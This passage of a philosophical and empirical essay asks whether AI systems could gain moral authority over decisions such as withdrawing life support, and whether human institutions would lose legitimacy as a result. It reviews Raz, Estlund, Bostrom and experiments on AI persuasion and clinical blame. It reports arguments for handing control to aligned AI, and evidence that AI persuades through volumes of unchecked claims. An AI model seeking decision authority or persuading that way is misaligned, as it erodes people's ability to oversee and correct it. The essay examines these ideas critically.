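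Raz also attached conditions to his test, which Kirby (2017) sets out in *The Service Conception*, and a machine could fail them. Under the independence condition, acting correctly must matter more than deciding for oneself. An algorithm might pick better spouses than people do, but most people would still have good reason to pick their own. The condition gives weaker support for leaving the decision to the committee, because its members already decide for somebody else. The autonomy at stake belongs to the man on the ventilator, and perhaps to the town that set up the committee.

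The dependence condition requires an authority's directives to come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to the people it directs. A system that its developer trained to shorten hospital stays would fail this condition. A system that accurately predicts what a thoughtful committee would decide is a harder case, because it might be weighing reasons or only imitating people who did.

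In 2006 Raz wrote that people must also be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they would be obeying it haphazardly. Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work conflict with this condition and that Raz has to choose between them. Under the condition, people still rely on their own judgement about whom to obey, but dropping it would mean that a machine could have authority over a town whose residents sincerely believed that it had none.

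People may be unable to tell whether a moral authority is legitimate, even if they try. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatable toys can easily accept that the board should decide. But if a rule affects something she does care about, she has to weigh acting more correctly against deciding for herself, and she may have no common scale for the two. Placani adds that the idea of acting more correctly may be too vague for anyone to tell whether the authority has helped. These problems hardly arise in choosing the right dose of a blood thinner, but they fully apply to deciding whether to withdraw treatment from a man whose daughters disagree.

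So a machine could pass Raz's test on dosage but fail it on the ventilator. Raz thought that authority varies with the subject and the person, so an expert pharmacologist may not need to defer to the government about drug safety even though most people do.

### What makes the expert the boss?

Some philosophers reject Raz's starting point, at least for politics. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture the conditions under which a democracy's authority is legitimate. The political philosopher David Estlund makes a similar point in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better therefore has the right to rule.

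Estlund grants that some people know better than others about politics. But he argues that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who knows better. Even if educated voters know more, they might share an unidentified bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. People could reasonably suspect the same of a machine that a handful of companies built and trained.

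Estlund still thinks authority can sometimes exist without consent. If a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, Estlund thinks the passenger has to obey even if he rejects her authority, because rejecting it would be wrong. A defender of machine authority could similarly argue that if a town would be wrong to turn down a system that saved many lives, its refusal may not count for much. I think this argument works best in emergencies, when everybody agrees on the goal and there is no time to debate.

 

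The ethics committee, by contrast, has had three weeks, and the daughters disagree about the goal itself.

*Automatic Authorities* (2024) separates three things that people can demand of power. It should serve justified ends, follow proper procedures, and be held by people with the authority to use it. Accuracy helps mainly with the first. A stranger who switched off a patient's ventilator would have no right to do so, even if a hospital committee would have made the same decision an hour later. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) similarly argues that justifying a decision doesn't show that the right procedure or the right people produced it.

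The point also applies to AI that does what its developers intend. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes alignment from the question of what gives anyone the right to set and enforce a system's objectives. It treats legitimacy as a matter of public recognition, but there is also a normative question of whether anyone's claim to that right is justified.

The philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's argument to algorithms in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that public decisions are legitimate partly because people can take part in them and understand them. As public bodies rely more on algorithms that few people can follow, people can do less of both, even if the results are good. Danaher considered resisting such systems or accommodating them by finding ways for people to keep up, but he thought neither was likely to work without giving up other things people value.

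One reply is that people are opaque too. Juries in many countries give no reasons, and a judge may not know why she found one witness more convincing than another. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* answers that the explanation legitimacy needs doesn't depend only on how well individuals understand their own minds. A court can publish its rules and evidence and allow an appeal. A hospital could similarly publish an AI system's objective and error rates and let families challenge the system's recommendations. Danaher's worry is therefore serious for many systems but partly fixable, whereas Estlund's question would remain even if everyone understood the machine perfectly.

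Democracies let experts make some decisions, such as when central bankers set interest rates that few legislators could work out for themselves. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this works because the legislature can still monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. With a superintelligent authority, he thinks, these checks would fail together, because each depends on people being able to understand what the authority is doing. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that even a perfectly kind ruler dominates people who can't effectively challenge him. Rost is writing about a machine far more capable than anything hospitals use, so his argument applies only weakly to the committee's system today. It would apply more strongly if the town could no longer tell whether the system was doing well.

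### Can a machine earn a moral track record?

All of this would matter less if nobody could show that a machine judged moral questions better. The hospital can check the system's prognoses against outcomes, but it is much less clear what to check its moral recommendations against. If the hospital uses the committee's own verdicts as the standard, the system can at best match the committee. A panel of ethicists might set a higher standard, but ethicists disagree. Satisfied families aren't proof either, since a family can be content with a wrong decision. Developers also train language models partly on which answers people approve of, so it isn't surprising when people approve of the answers.

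A moral track record is possible, however. In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), the philosopher David Enoch describes a man who tends to support wars when they start and later conclude that they were unjust, while his friend tends to reach that conclusion sooner. He can learn that his friend is the better judge without an independent list of just wars. A machine could earn trust the same way if committee members kept concluding, a year later, that it had been right where they had disagreed. The hospital would have to hide which verdict came from the machine, and even then the members' views might have shifted because they had spent the year reading its arguments.

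Without such a record, people may assume that anything so clever must also be wise. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. A system could be brilliant at planning and use that skill to empty hospital beds. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that clever machines are likely to have bad goals. Developers try to train models to behave well, and a model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing has probably picked up a good deal about morality. But any good conduct or moral knowledge would come from that training, and a gold medal in mathematics would be poor evidence of either.

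Some moral realists, who believe that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks, would resist the thesis. On a broadly Kantian view, a fully rational agent would recognise what is right and be moved to do it, so a sufficiently intelligent agent might also have good goals. David Chalmers discussed this possibility in *The Singularity* (2010) and contrasted it with the view, associated with Hume, that reason serves whatever goals an agent has. Other realists think that an agent could know what is right and not care. Bostrom replies to the Kantians that a machine could be superb at finding means to its ends and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. The two sides therefore partly disagree about what "intelligence" covers. Benchmarks in mathematics and forecasting measure something closer to Bostrom's sense, so even a Kantian should hesitate to treat a high score as evidence of good goals.

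Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov raise a different difficulty in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025). They examine three ways of giving AI systems values: collecting moral opinions from large numbers of people, training on human ratings of a model's answers, and training a model to follow a written list of principles. They argue that none gives people a good reason to accept the output on questions where reasonable people disagree. People would have a reason to believe the raters if they were moral experts, and a reason to go along with them anyway if they had been authorised to settle the matter, but neither is true. The daughter who wants treatment to continue has no reason to give way because most raters preferred another answer.

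This doesn't affect uncontroversial questions, such as whether a doctor may lie about test results to win a bet. The people on the committee aren't infallible moral experts either. If the committee has an advantage, it is political, because the town can see who its members are, argue with them and replace them.

### Doing right on another's word

Suppose a machine did earn a track record of good moral judgement. The philosopher Robert Howell imagined such a machine in 2014, an app called Google Morals that people could consult about right and wrong as they consult a map for directions. Many people who would happily follow the map feel uneasy about following the app, and philosophers who study moral testimony have tried to work out whether that unease is justified.

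Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that someone who relies on another's word can have a true moral belief without moral understanding. Such understanding includes being able to explain why an act is wrong and to judge new cases. The lawyer who votes to withdraw treatment because the system recommends it may vote correctly. But if the next patient has brief moments of awareness, she won't know whether the same reasons apply, and she will have little to tell the daughter who asks her why.

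Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish deferring to a source from being inspired by one. A listener defers when she takes a friend's word that it is raining, and is inspired when he points at the window and she sees the rain for herself. They want AI moral advisers to work like the pointing friend, asking questions and leaving the user to reach the conclusion. Inspiration can work even when the source is unreliable. In one of their examples, a colleague's standing joke about a biologist's bad statistics prompts her to think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. They argue for this design on philosophical grounds and report no trial of it, and a system that asks leading questions could steer people as firmly as one that gives orders.

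Enoch disagrees. He argues that when deferring to a better judge would lower the risk of wronging somebody, people who refuse for the sake of their own moral understanding put their own improvement ahead of the person who might get hurt. This is hard to answer in a single case, because the man on the ventilator has no stake in the lawyer's moral education. But Hills's worry becomes more serious as people keep deferring. A lawyer loses very little by doing it once, whereas after everyone in a hospital has done it for twenty years, there may be nobody left who would notice if the system started to go wrong.

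In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that when a doctor or judge makes a decision about someone, that person is owed "recognition respect", the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent. On her account, giving this respect requires somebody who understands what the decision means for this particular life, endorses it and carries the responsibility, which she calls bearing the moral weight. She thinks an AI system can't do this even if it always reaches the same conclusions as human experts, partly because it doesn't share human vulnerability. She also thinks that people who hand such decisions to AI degrade their own dignity, because they stop exercising responsibility for themselves and their society.

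Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should work out which. Having a person sign off on a machine's decision might not be enough, since people who supervise a machine are under pressure to agree with it. She allows exceptions. For example, a defendant from a group that the courts have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge.

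Her argument allows a lot of AI advice. A doctor who studied the system's recommendation, came to agree with it and explained it to the daughters in person could still bear the moral weight. The argument also sets a standard that many human institutions fail to meet. A judge who hears dozens of cases in a morning may not recognise anybody in Susienka's sense, and the defendants might then reasonably prefer whichever process makes fewer mistakes.

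### The case for handing over decisions

Human judgement can be very inconsistent. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Unless the two judges saw very different cases, at least one of them was often badly wrong, and we can see this without a theory of who deserves asylum. The difficulty of proving that a machine judges moral questions well is therefore no defence of the people who judge them now.

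Landes and colleagues use charitable donations to illustrate several reasons why people fall short. A donor may not know what the charity does with the money. She may choose a local cause because it moves her, when the money would do more good elsewhere. Or she may know what she ought to do and still spend the money on herself.

Davidson goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could be much better on all three counts. Kulveit and colleagues fear a state that treats human decisions as a security risk. Davidson replies that the state could reasonably take this view, and compares it to not wanting a ten-year-old to make big decisions. He thinks that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He also suggests that giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests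 could fix much of the loss of oversight.

Estlund's question can seem complacent next to this, because an asylum seeker whom the harsher judge sends back to danger gains nothing from the judge having been properly appointed. People have also been right to withdraw legitimacy before. The rights of kings to rule their subjects and of husbands to decide for their wives were once widely accepted, and it was moral progress when people stopped accepting them.

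In those cases, though, authority passed to the people who had been living under it. Giving it to a machine would move it further from them unless they controlled the machine. Davidson's argument also depends heavily on the AI being "aligned", as he makes clear, and people would have to know that it was before they could responsibly hand anything over. The comparison with the ten-year-old assumes that somebody has established who the adult is. Parents also answer to other adults, and their authority ends when the child grows up.

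Consistency does not guarantee fairness either. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. It wrongly flagged black defendants as high risk more often than other defendants. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms, and much of the dispute is about what counts as fair. If a court system gave every asylum case to one program, outcomes would no longer depend on which judge an applicant was assigned, but if the program had learned the harsher judge's standards, every applicant would face them. A less drastic reform would be to use the program to find judges whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues' and require those judges to explain why.

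### When losing legitimacy would be a harm

A loss of legitimacy would be a correction if people had trusted a human institution too much and learned this from evidence about how well it did what they trusted it to do. If the hospital's system showed that the committee had for ten years overestimated patients' chances of waking, the committee should lose its standing on prognosis. If the system showed that the committee gave less weight to the wishes of poor families, the town should trust its moral judgement less too, and people could agree on that even if they disagreed about ventilators.

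Transferring the decision itself would take more. The machine would need a track record on moral questions that sceptics could examine, and the people living under its decisions would need to have accepted it through a procedure they could contest. They would also need to be able to take the decision back, so enough people would have to stay in practice at making it. Even this wouldn't be enough for some decisions, because having a particular person or community make them matters more than how well they turn out.

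The loss would be harmful if a committee that was doing its job well lost the town's acceptance because the machine was good at something else, such as mathematics or prognosis. It would also be harmful if the machine decided well for years but the town lost the ability to notice or correct a decline. The loss could be harmful even if acceptance didn't transfer to the machine. If families accepted neither the committee's decisions nor the machine's, the hospital couldn't settle a disagreement in a way both daughters could live with.

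## Experiments on whether people treat capable machines as moral authorities

Psychologists now have fairly good evidence that people tend to expect more intelligent machines to be more moral. They have much less evidence that people want such machines to settle moral questions, and very little on whether the rise of these machines lowers people's opinion of human judges.

### OmegaAI and Tom

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It reports nine studies with about 3,900 people, mostly British, recruited online. The researchers preregistered all nine, recording their plans before collecting the data.

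In the main studies, some participants read about a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI and others about a man called Tom. In one version of the text, experts had tested OmegaAI's or Tom's intelligence and found it either extremely high or very low. Participants were asked to suppose that the experts were right, and were told nothing about values or character. They then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected OmegaAI or Tom to be, on scales from 1 to 7. They expected the highly intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was OmegaAI or Tom.

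In a second design, which Myers and Everett call augmentation, each participant rated the same agent twice. Participants first read about either OmegaAI or Tom, described as having very low intelligence. They then read that a breakthrough in machine learning, or a pill in Tom's case, had quickly raised the agent's intelligence to a superhuman level. Nothing else about the agent changed, so a higher morality rating suggests that people infer morality from intelligence, and don't merely think that the two often occur together. Morality ratings rose for both agents, by about 0.9 of a point more for OmegaAI than for Tom.

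"Moral" could mean just well informed about morality, and a more intelligent machine might well know more about what people consider wrong. In later studies, Myers and Everett therefore told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to how Bostrom uses the word in the orthogonality thesis. They also divided morality into moral competence and moral motivation. Competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was right or wrong. Motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, to help others and to be fair.

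In Study 2b, which had 362 participants, the augmentation raised ratings of both competence and motivation. Competence rose about equally for Tom and OmegaAI, but motivation rose more for OmegaAI (d = 1.07) than for Tom (d = 0.56). The effect size d expresses a change in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. So participants who had read only that the machine had become better at achieving its goals also concluded that it had become kinder.

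Some would say these people were right. Myers and Everett accept that today's more capable models tend to match human moral intuitions better, but attribute this to deliberate and expensive safety training. If so, people may be roughly right for the wrong reason, and would misjudge a powerful model whose developer had skipped that training.

The evidence for a difference between OmegaAI and Tom is weaker than the evidence for the basic finding. A very unintelligent machine may seem to have no motives at all, whereas an unintelligent man can still seem kind, so OmegaAI probably had more room to improve. When Myers and Everett asked another 365 people directly how much the breakthrough would change the agent's morality, the participants expected about the same change in both. People who rate the same agent twice may also guess that the researchers are hoping for a change. But intelligence also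 raised perceived morality in the studies where each participant read only one description, which such guessing can't explain.

In Study 2a, participants also rated humans higher than AI on both moral competence and moral motivation. They trusted the highly intelligent AI about as much as the human, so intelligence helped the AI match the human on trust but not exceed it.

Greater intelligence also did not reliably make AI seem safer. It had no clear effect on perceived danger in two of the main studies and lowered it slightly in Study 2b, though Myers and Everett call that evidence weak. In the study that asked directly about change, participants expected a smarter OmegaAI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These beliefs are compatible, because a capable agent can do more damage if it goes wrong. Someone who held both might reasonably want the machine's advice but object to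 giving it the final say.

### Following advice from a source with little authority

People can follow a machine's moral advice even when they do not see the machine as much of an authority. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people from an American online panel whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley, if that were the only way to stop it from killing five people. Before answering, each participant read a short piece of advice for or against pushing the stranger.

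ChatGPT had written all the advice in December 2022, soon after its release. Krügel and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor". They also removed the supporting argument from half of the versions, leaving only the recommendation. The table shows the share of participants who then thought it right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
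|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice shifted judgements by 43 percentage points even in the top row. Whether it came from ChatGPT or a moral advisor, and whether it included an argument, made no statistically detectable difference. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't separate the effects of the two recommendations. Other research has found that most people think it wrong to push, which suggests that the advice to push had the larger effect.

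Participants afterwards rated the plausibility of the advice and the moral authority of its source from 0 to 6. Some thought the advice came from ChatGPT, while others thought the same advice came from a moral advisor. Among those who had followed advice that included an argument, the ChatGPT group rated the advice more plausible on average (4.31 against 3.79) but rated its source lower in moral authority (2.79 against 3.19).

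Krügel and colleagues think that participants were rationalising. On their account, people find a dilemma uncomfortable, accept any advice that ends the discomfort, and then look for a respectable reason to have followed it. Someone who can't cite ChatGPT's moral authority can still tell herself that its argument was good. A simpler explanation is that people expected little from a chatbot in 2023 and were pleasantly surprised. The comparison may also be biased, because these ratings come only from people who followed the advice, and those who follow a chatbot may differ from those who follow a human expert. Any such bias is probably small, since the two sources persuaded similar shares of people. The experiment doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

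The experiment does separate influence from perceived legitimacy. If people followed advice in proportion to the authority they saw in its source, ChatGPT should have influenced them less than the moral advisor did, but the experiment found no detectable difference. So a hospital would have little reason to be reassured if its ethics committee doubted the AI system's authority, since people who doubted ChatGPT's authority followed its advice anyway. And because participants were just as ready to follow the supposed human, the experiment gives no reason to think that people are suggestible in this way only to machines.

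Models' advice has changed since then. By the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up their results, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took sides. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two later OpenAI models on the bridge dilemma, 1,000 times each. GPT-4o advised against pushing in 89% of its answers and never advised in favour. o1-mini advised in favour in 40% and against in 19%, and refused to answer in most of the rest. If users are as easily influenced as Krügel's participants, their judgement could depend on which model they use.

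Models will also judge more ordinary quarrels. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) tested four models on 690 invented disputes between partners, colleagues and others, each with a question about who was in the wrong. None ever refused outright. Three usually offered perspective without a verdict, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time.

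### Good answers from a source that people doubt

People often prefer a machine's moral argument to a human's when they don't know who wrote them. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student on an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers had picked the best student answers from a group of 68 students.

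Participants didn't yet know that AI was involved, and only seven guessed. They said which passage in each pair seemed more intelligent, more trustworthy, more virtuous and so on, or that they had no preference. GPT-4 did better on most of these qualities, though not on compassion. A typical participant chose GPT-4 over the student for intelligence in three more pairs than the reverse, and for trustworthiness, virtue and fairness in one more. The reported overall effect is large because so many participants leaned the same way, although each leaned only a little.

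Aharoni and colleagues then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80% of participants were right on more than half of the pairs. The computer's passages were slightly longer, and many participants cited length and word choice as clues, so length and word choice may also have affected the earlier ratings.

At the end, participants rated their willingness to ask an AI for moral advice at an average of 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. They also thought it rather unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence, with an average of 2.62. They had just preferred GPT-4's passages, which suggests that people can like a machine's moral reasoning and still not consider the machine the right source of moral advice.

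The pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* compared GPT-4 with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, a much more demanding comparison than undergraduates. Researchers took 20 readers' dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, Appiah's New York Times column, and asked people with experience of ethical decisions whether his advice or GPT-4's was more useful. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less. The researchers wanted to extend earlier findings that language models can give high-quality ethical advice from a single prompt.

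A contest of this kind can show that a model's advice is as useful as an expert's. But Appiah's readers don't have to follow his advice, so a model that beat him would have only the authority of a good columnist. The daughters of the man on the ventilator could find such advice helpful and still expect the committee to decide.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) similarly summarise this research as showing that people often find AI advice more balanced or empathetic than human advice, but remain reluctant to delegate moral authority to machines. In their own experiments, people and eight models chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. People picked the less popular patient about 17% of the time, while no model did so more than about 6% of the time. Dickerson and colleagues worry that such uniform answers make one option look authoritative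 and hide reasonable disagreement, but they didn't test whether users see the answers that way.

### Enforcing a moral rule and making one

People's willingness to accept a machine depends partly on its job. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral decision-making, which is working out what is acceptable, from moral compliance, which is enforcing rules that others have already set. An AI used for compliance might, for example, check a clothing company's suppliers against an existing ban on forced labour.

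In the fifth study, 302 Americans read about such a company. One group read that it had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them. The other read that it needed someone to define the standards. Everyone then marked on a slider whether a human called Everett or an AI called Evalu8 would lead to more ethical results, from 0 (strong preference for the human) to 100 (strong preference for the AI). The average was 46.89 when the job was to apply standards and 34.47 when it was to define them.

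Both averages are below 50, so people leaned towards the human even for compliance, though only slightly. Opinions also varied widely within each group. When asked to explain their answers, 52% of the decision-making group mentioned morality needing human feeling or judgement, compared with 33% of the compliance group. The compliance group more often cited the AI's lack of selfish motives, at 35% against 18%.

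The first four studies concerned only compliance, and their results were more favourable to AI. For instance, people were somewhat more willing to buy running shoes if an AI rather than an executive had checked the ethics of their manufacture (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to suspicion of human motives. In a study about a bank, participants saw more ulterior motive in the human than in the AI, but an attempt to confirm the explanation failed. The AI's advantage should have disappeared when participants read that the human or the AI had previously put profit before ethics, but it stayed about the same. The researchers argue that distrust of human motives is too deep for one sentence to remove. Something else may also have produced part of the advantage.

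These scenarios gave the humans a reason to cheat, usually bonuses that depended on profit. A machine may well look good beside an executive whose bonus is at stake. It would have less of an advantage over an ethics committee whose members gain nothing from either verdict, unless local people suspected the hospital of filling the committee with its supporters. So people might first let machines enforce rules where they already distrust the human enforcers. The experiments give less reason to expect that people would let machines write the rules.

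### Winning the argument

A machine that people don't accept as an authority can still affect moral and political decisions by persuading those who make them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

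The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. Many of the debaters then returned to spend about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

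The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits also cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across people and machines, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at noticing which partners had told them untrue things.

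In the final experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised about 7p more per person than a neutral chat did, and the AI raised about 21p more. The AI's advantage therefore applied to donations as well as opinions, though the amounts were small.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

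Arguments mattered to Hackenburg's participants, whereas Krügel's followed recommendations just as readily without them. One likely reason is that new facts can bear on a policy question, while in the bridge dilemma everyone already knows how many people will die. This kind of persuasion isn't deference, because people can change their minds over a machine's claims without thinking that its word should count for anything. But it also differs from the case of the chaplain on the ethics committee, who reads the system's reasoning and finds a consideration she had missed, because Hackenburg's participants were responding to a stream of claims that they mostly couldn't check. If one daughter brought an AI-written case to the committee and the other spoke for herself, the committee could keep all of its formal authority and still have its decision determined by who had the better software.

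### Whether human judges lost any standing

None of these experiments measured whether human judgement lost standing as the machine's rose. Suppose the town rates the committee's right to decide at 70 out of 100 and the AI system's at 30. After a year of accurate prognoses, the system's rating rises to 60. If the committee's rating stays at 70, people have gained a second source that they respect. The erosion hypothesis predicts that the committee's rating would fall, say, to 50. Myers and Everett's results fit either outcome, because each participant rated only one of OmegaAI and Tom, and nobody rated a human judge before and after the machine improved.

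Nyilasy's slider puts a human and an AI on the same scale, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. A participant who came to think better of Evalu8 would give the same answer as one who came to think worse of Everett. Krügel's participants rated moral authority only once, and only for the source whose advice they had read.

Another difficulty is that most participants responded to a page of text or a short conversation, usually in a single sitting. Nearly all were paid volunteers from online panels in a few rich English-speaking countries. The erosion hypothesis is about people who live for years under the decisions of committees and courts that they know. Repeated contact with a good machine might build respect for it, or users might learn where it fails. Only Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for months, and they measured opinions on policy, not views about who should decide.

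The experiments on moral advice also used old models. Krügel's participants in 2023 read output from a chatbot that was a few months old, and Aharoni's reported little recent experience with such systems. None of them had seen an AI beat people in a forecasting contest or solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems. Myers and Everett instead told participants to assume that OmegaAI was brilliant, but that is different from watching a machine outperform people they used to rely on.

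## Experiments on fairness and blame when people and machines disagree

Mock-juror studies come closer to that situation, because participants learn that a machine got a case right and a doctor got it wrong. In most of these studies, people blame a doctor more for rejecting good advice from an AI than for following bad advice. Yet experiments on courts find that people consider a human judge fairer than an algorithm. These results look hard to reconcile, since one might expect a public that prefers human decision-makers to forgive them for disagreeing with a machine.

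### Doctors who reject the machine's advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran what they believed was the first experiment of this kind, in March 2020. American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used a system called Oncology-AI to suggest chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The main analysis covered 1,356 people, after excluding about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

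Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023. They also surveyed 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors, because German courts have no lay jury and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings. A higher number means the decision seemed more reasonable, and so less likely to make the doctor liable.

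| Advice and response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a slip.)

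In 2020, participants cared more about whether the doctor had agreed with the machine than about whether the treatment was normal. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if Oncology-AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had recommended the unusual one, a difference of 1.22 points. The machine's support also added 1.22 points for doctors who gave the unusual dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one added only 0.68.

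By 2023, the machine's support added only 0.42 points to the American public's ratings. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as medical AI became more common. The 2023 result is only weak evidence against that prediction, because two samples three years apart don't establish a trend and the later study excluded nearly half of its American participants.

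The experiments give little support to legal scholars' worry that doctors would be afraid to follow unusual AI advice because the law has traditionally favoured standard care. When the system recommended the unusual dose, all three groups in the later study rated accepting and rejecting it about equally, so doctors got no clear protection from rejecting it and giving the standard treatment. The German doctors rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one, but they were volunteers from four academic hospitals and may have been more comfortable with new technology than most court experts.

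Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in the journal NEJM AI. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, one about a missed brain bleed and the other about a missed abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

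Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told what proportion of the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Among those who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people tend to see AI as magic, and that learning it makes mistakes makes them more sympathetic to radiologists, including those who contradict it. That may be right, but the radiologist hadn't contradicted the AI in this version. Participants might instead have concluded that the bleed must have been hard to see if even a fairly reliable system missed it.

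The same team found that people's judgement of a radiologist also depends on whether she reads the scan without the AI first. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist disagreed, and a blood-thinning drug left the patient with irreversible brain damage. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result already visible, and 52.9% when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

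She made the same mistake in both versions, so the extra reading probably made her look more careful. An ethics committee could copy the routine by writing down a provisional verdict before anyone sees the system's recommendation. This might not always help, though. AJMC (2026), reporting on the study, notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the problem.

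None of these experiments included a human colleague who gave the same advice as the machine. If a second radiologist had spotted the bleed, jurors might have blamed the first one just as harshly for ignoring her. In that case, the experiments would mainly show how people judge a doctor who ignores a correct warning, and would provide little evidence about whether people give AI special standing. The participants also judged a short description of a case on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, although lawyers settle them partly by guessing what a jury would do.

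### When it is safer to follow a machine that is probably wrong

Unequal blame can lead people to follow a machine even when they have good reason to think it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system disagree about whether a scan shows a bleed, so exactly one of them is right. Let r be the chance that the radiologist is right, B_o the blame she gets for wrongly overriding the machine, and B_f the blame she gets for wrongly following it.

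If she overrides the machine, she is wrong with probability 1 − r, so her expected blame is (1 − r) × B_o. If she follows it, she is wrong with probability r, and her expected blame is r × B_f. Overriding therefore minimises her expected blame only if

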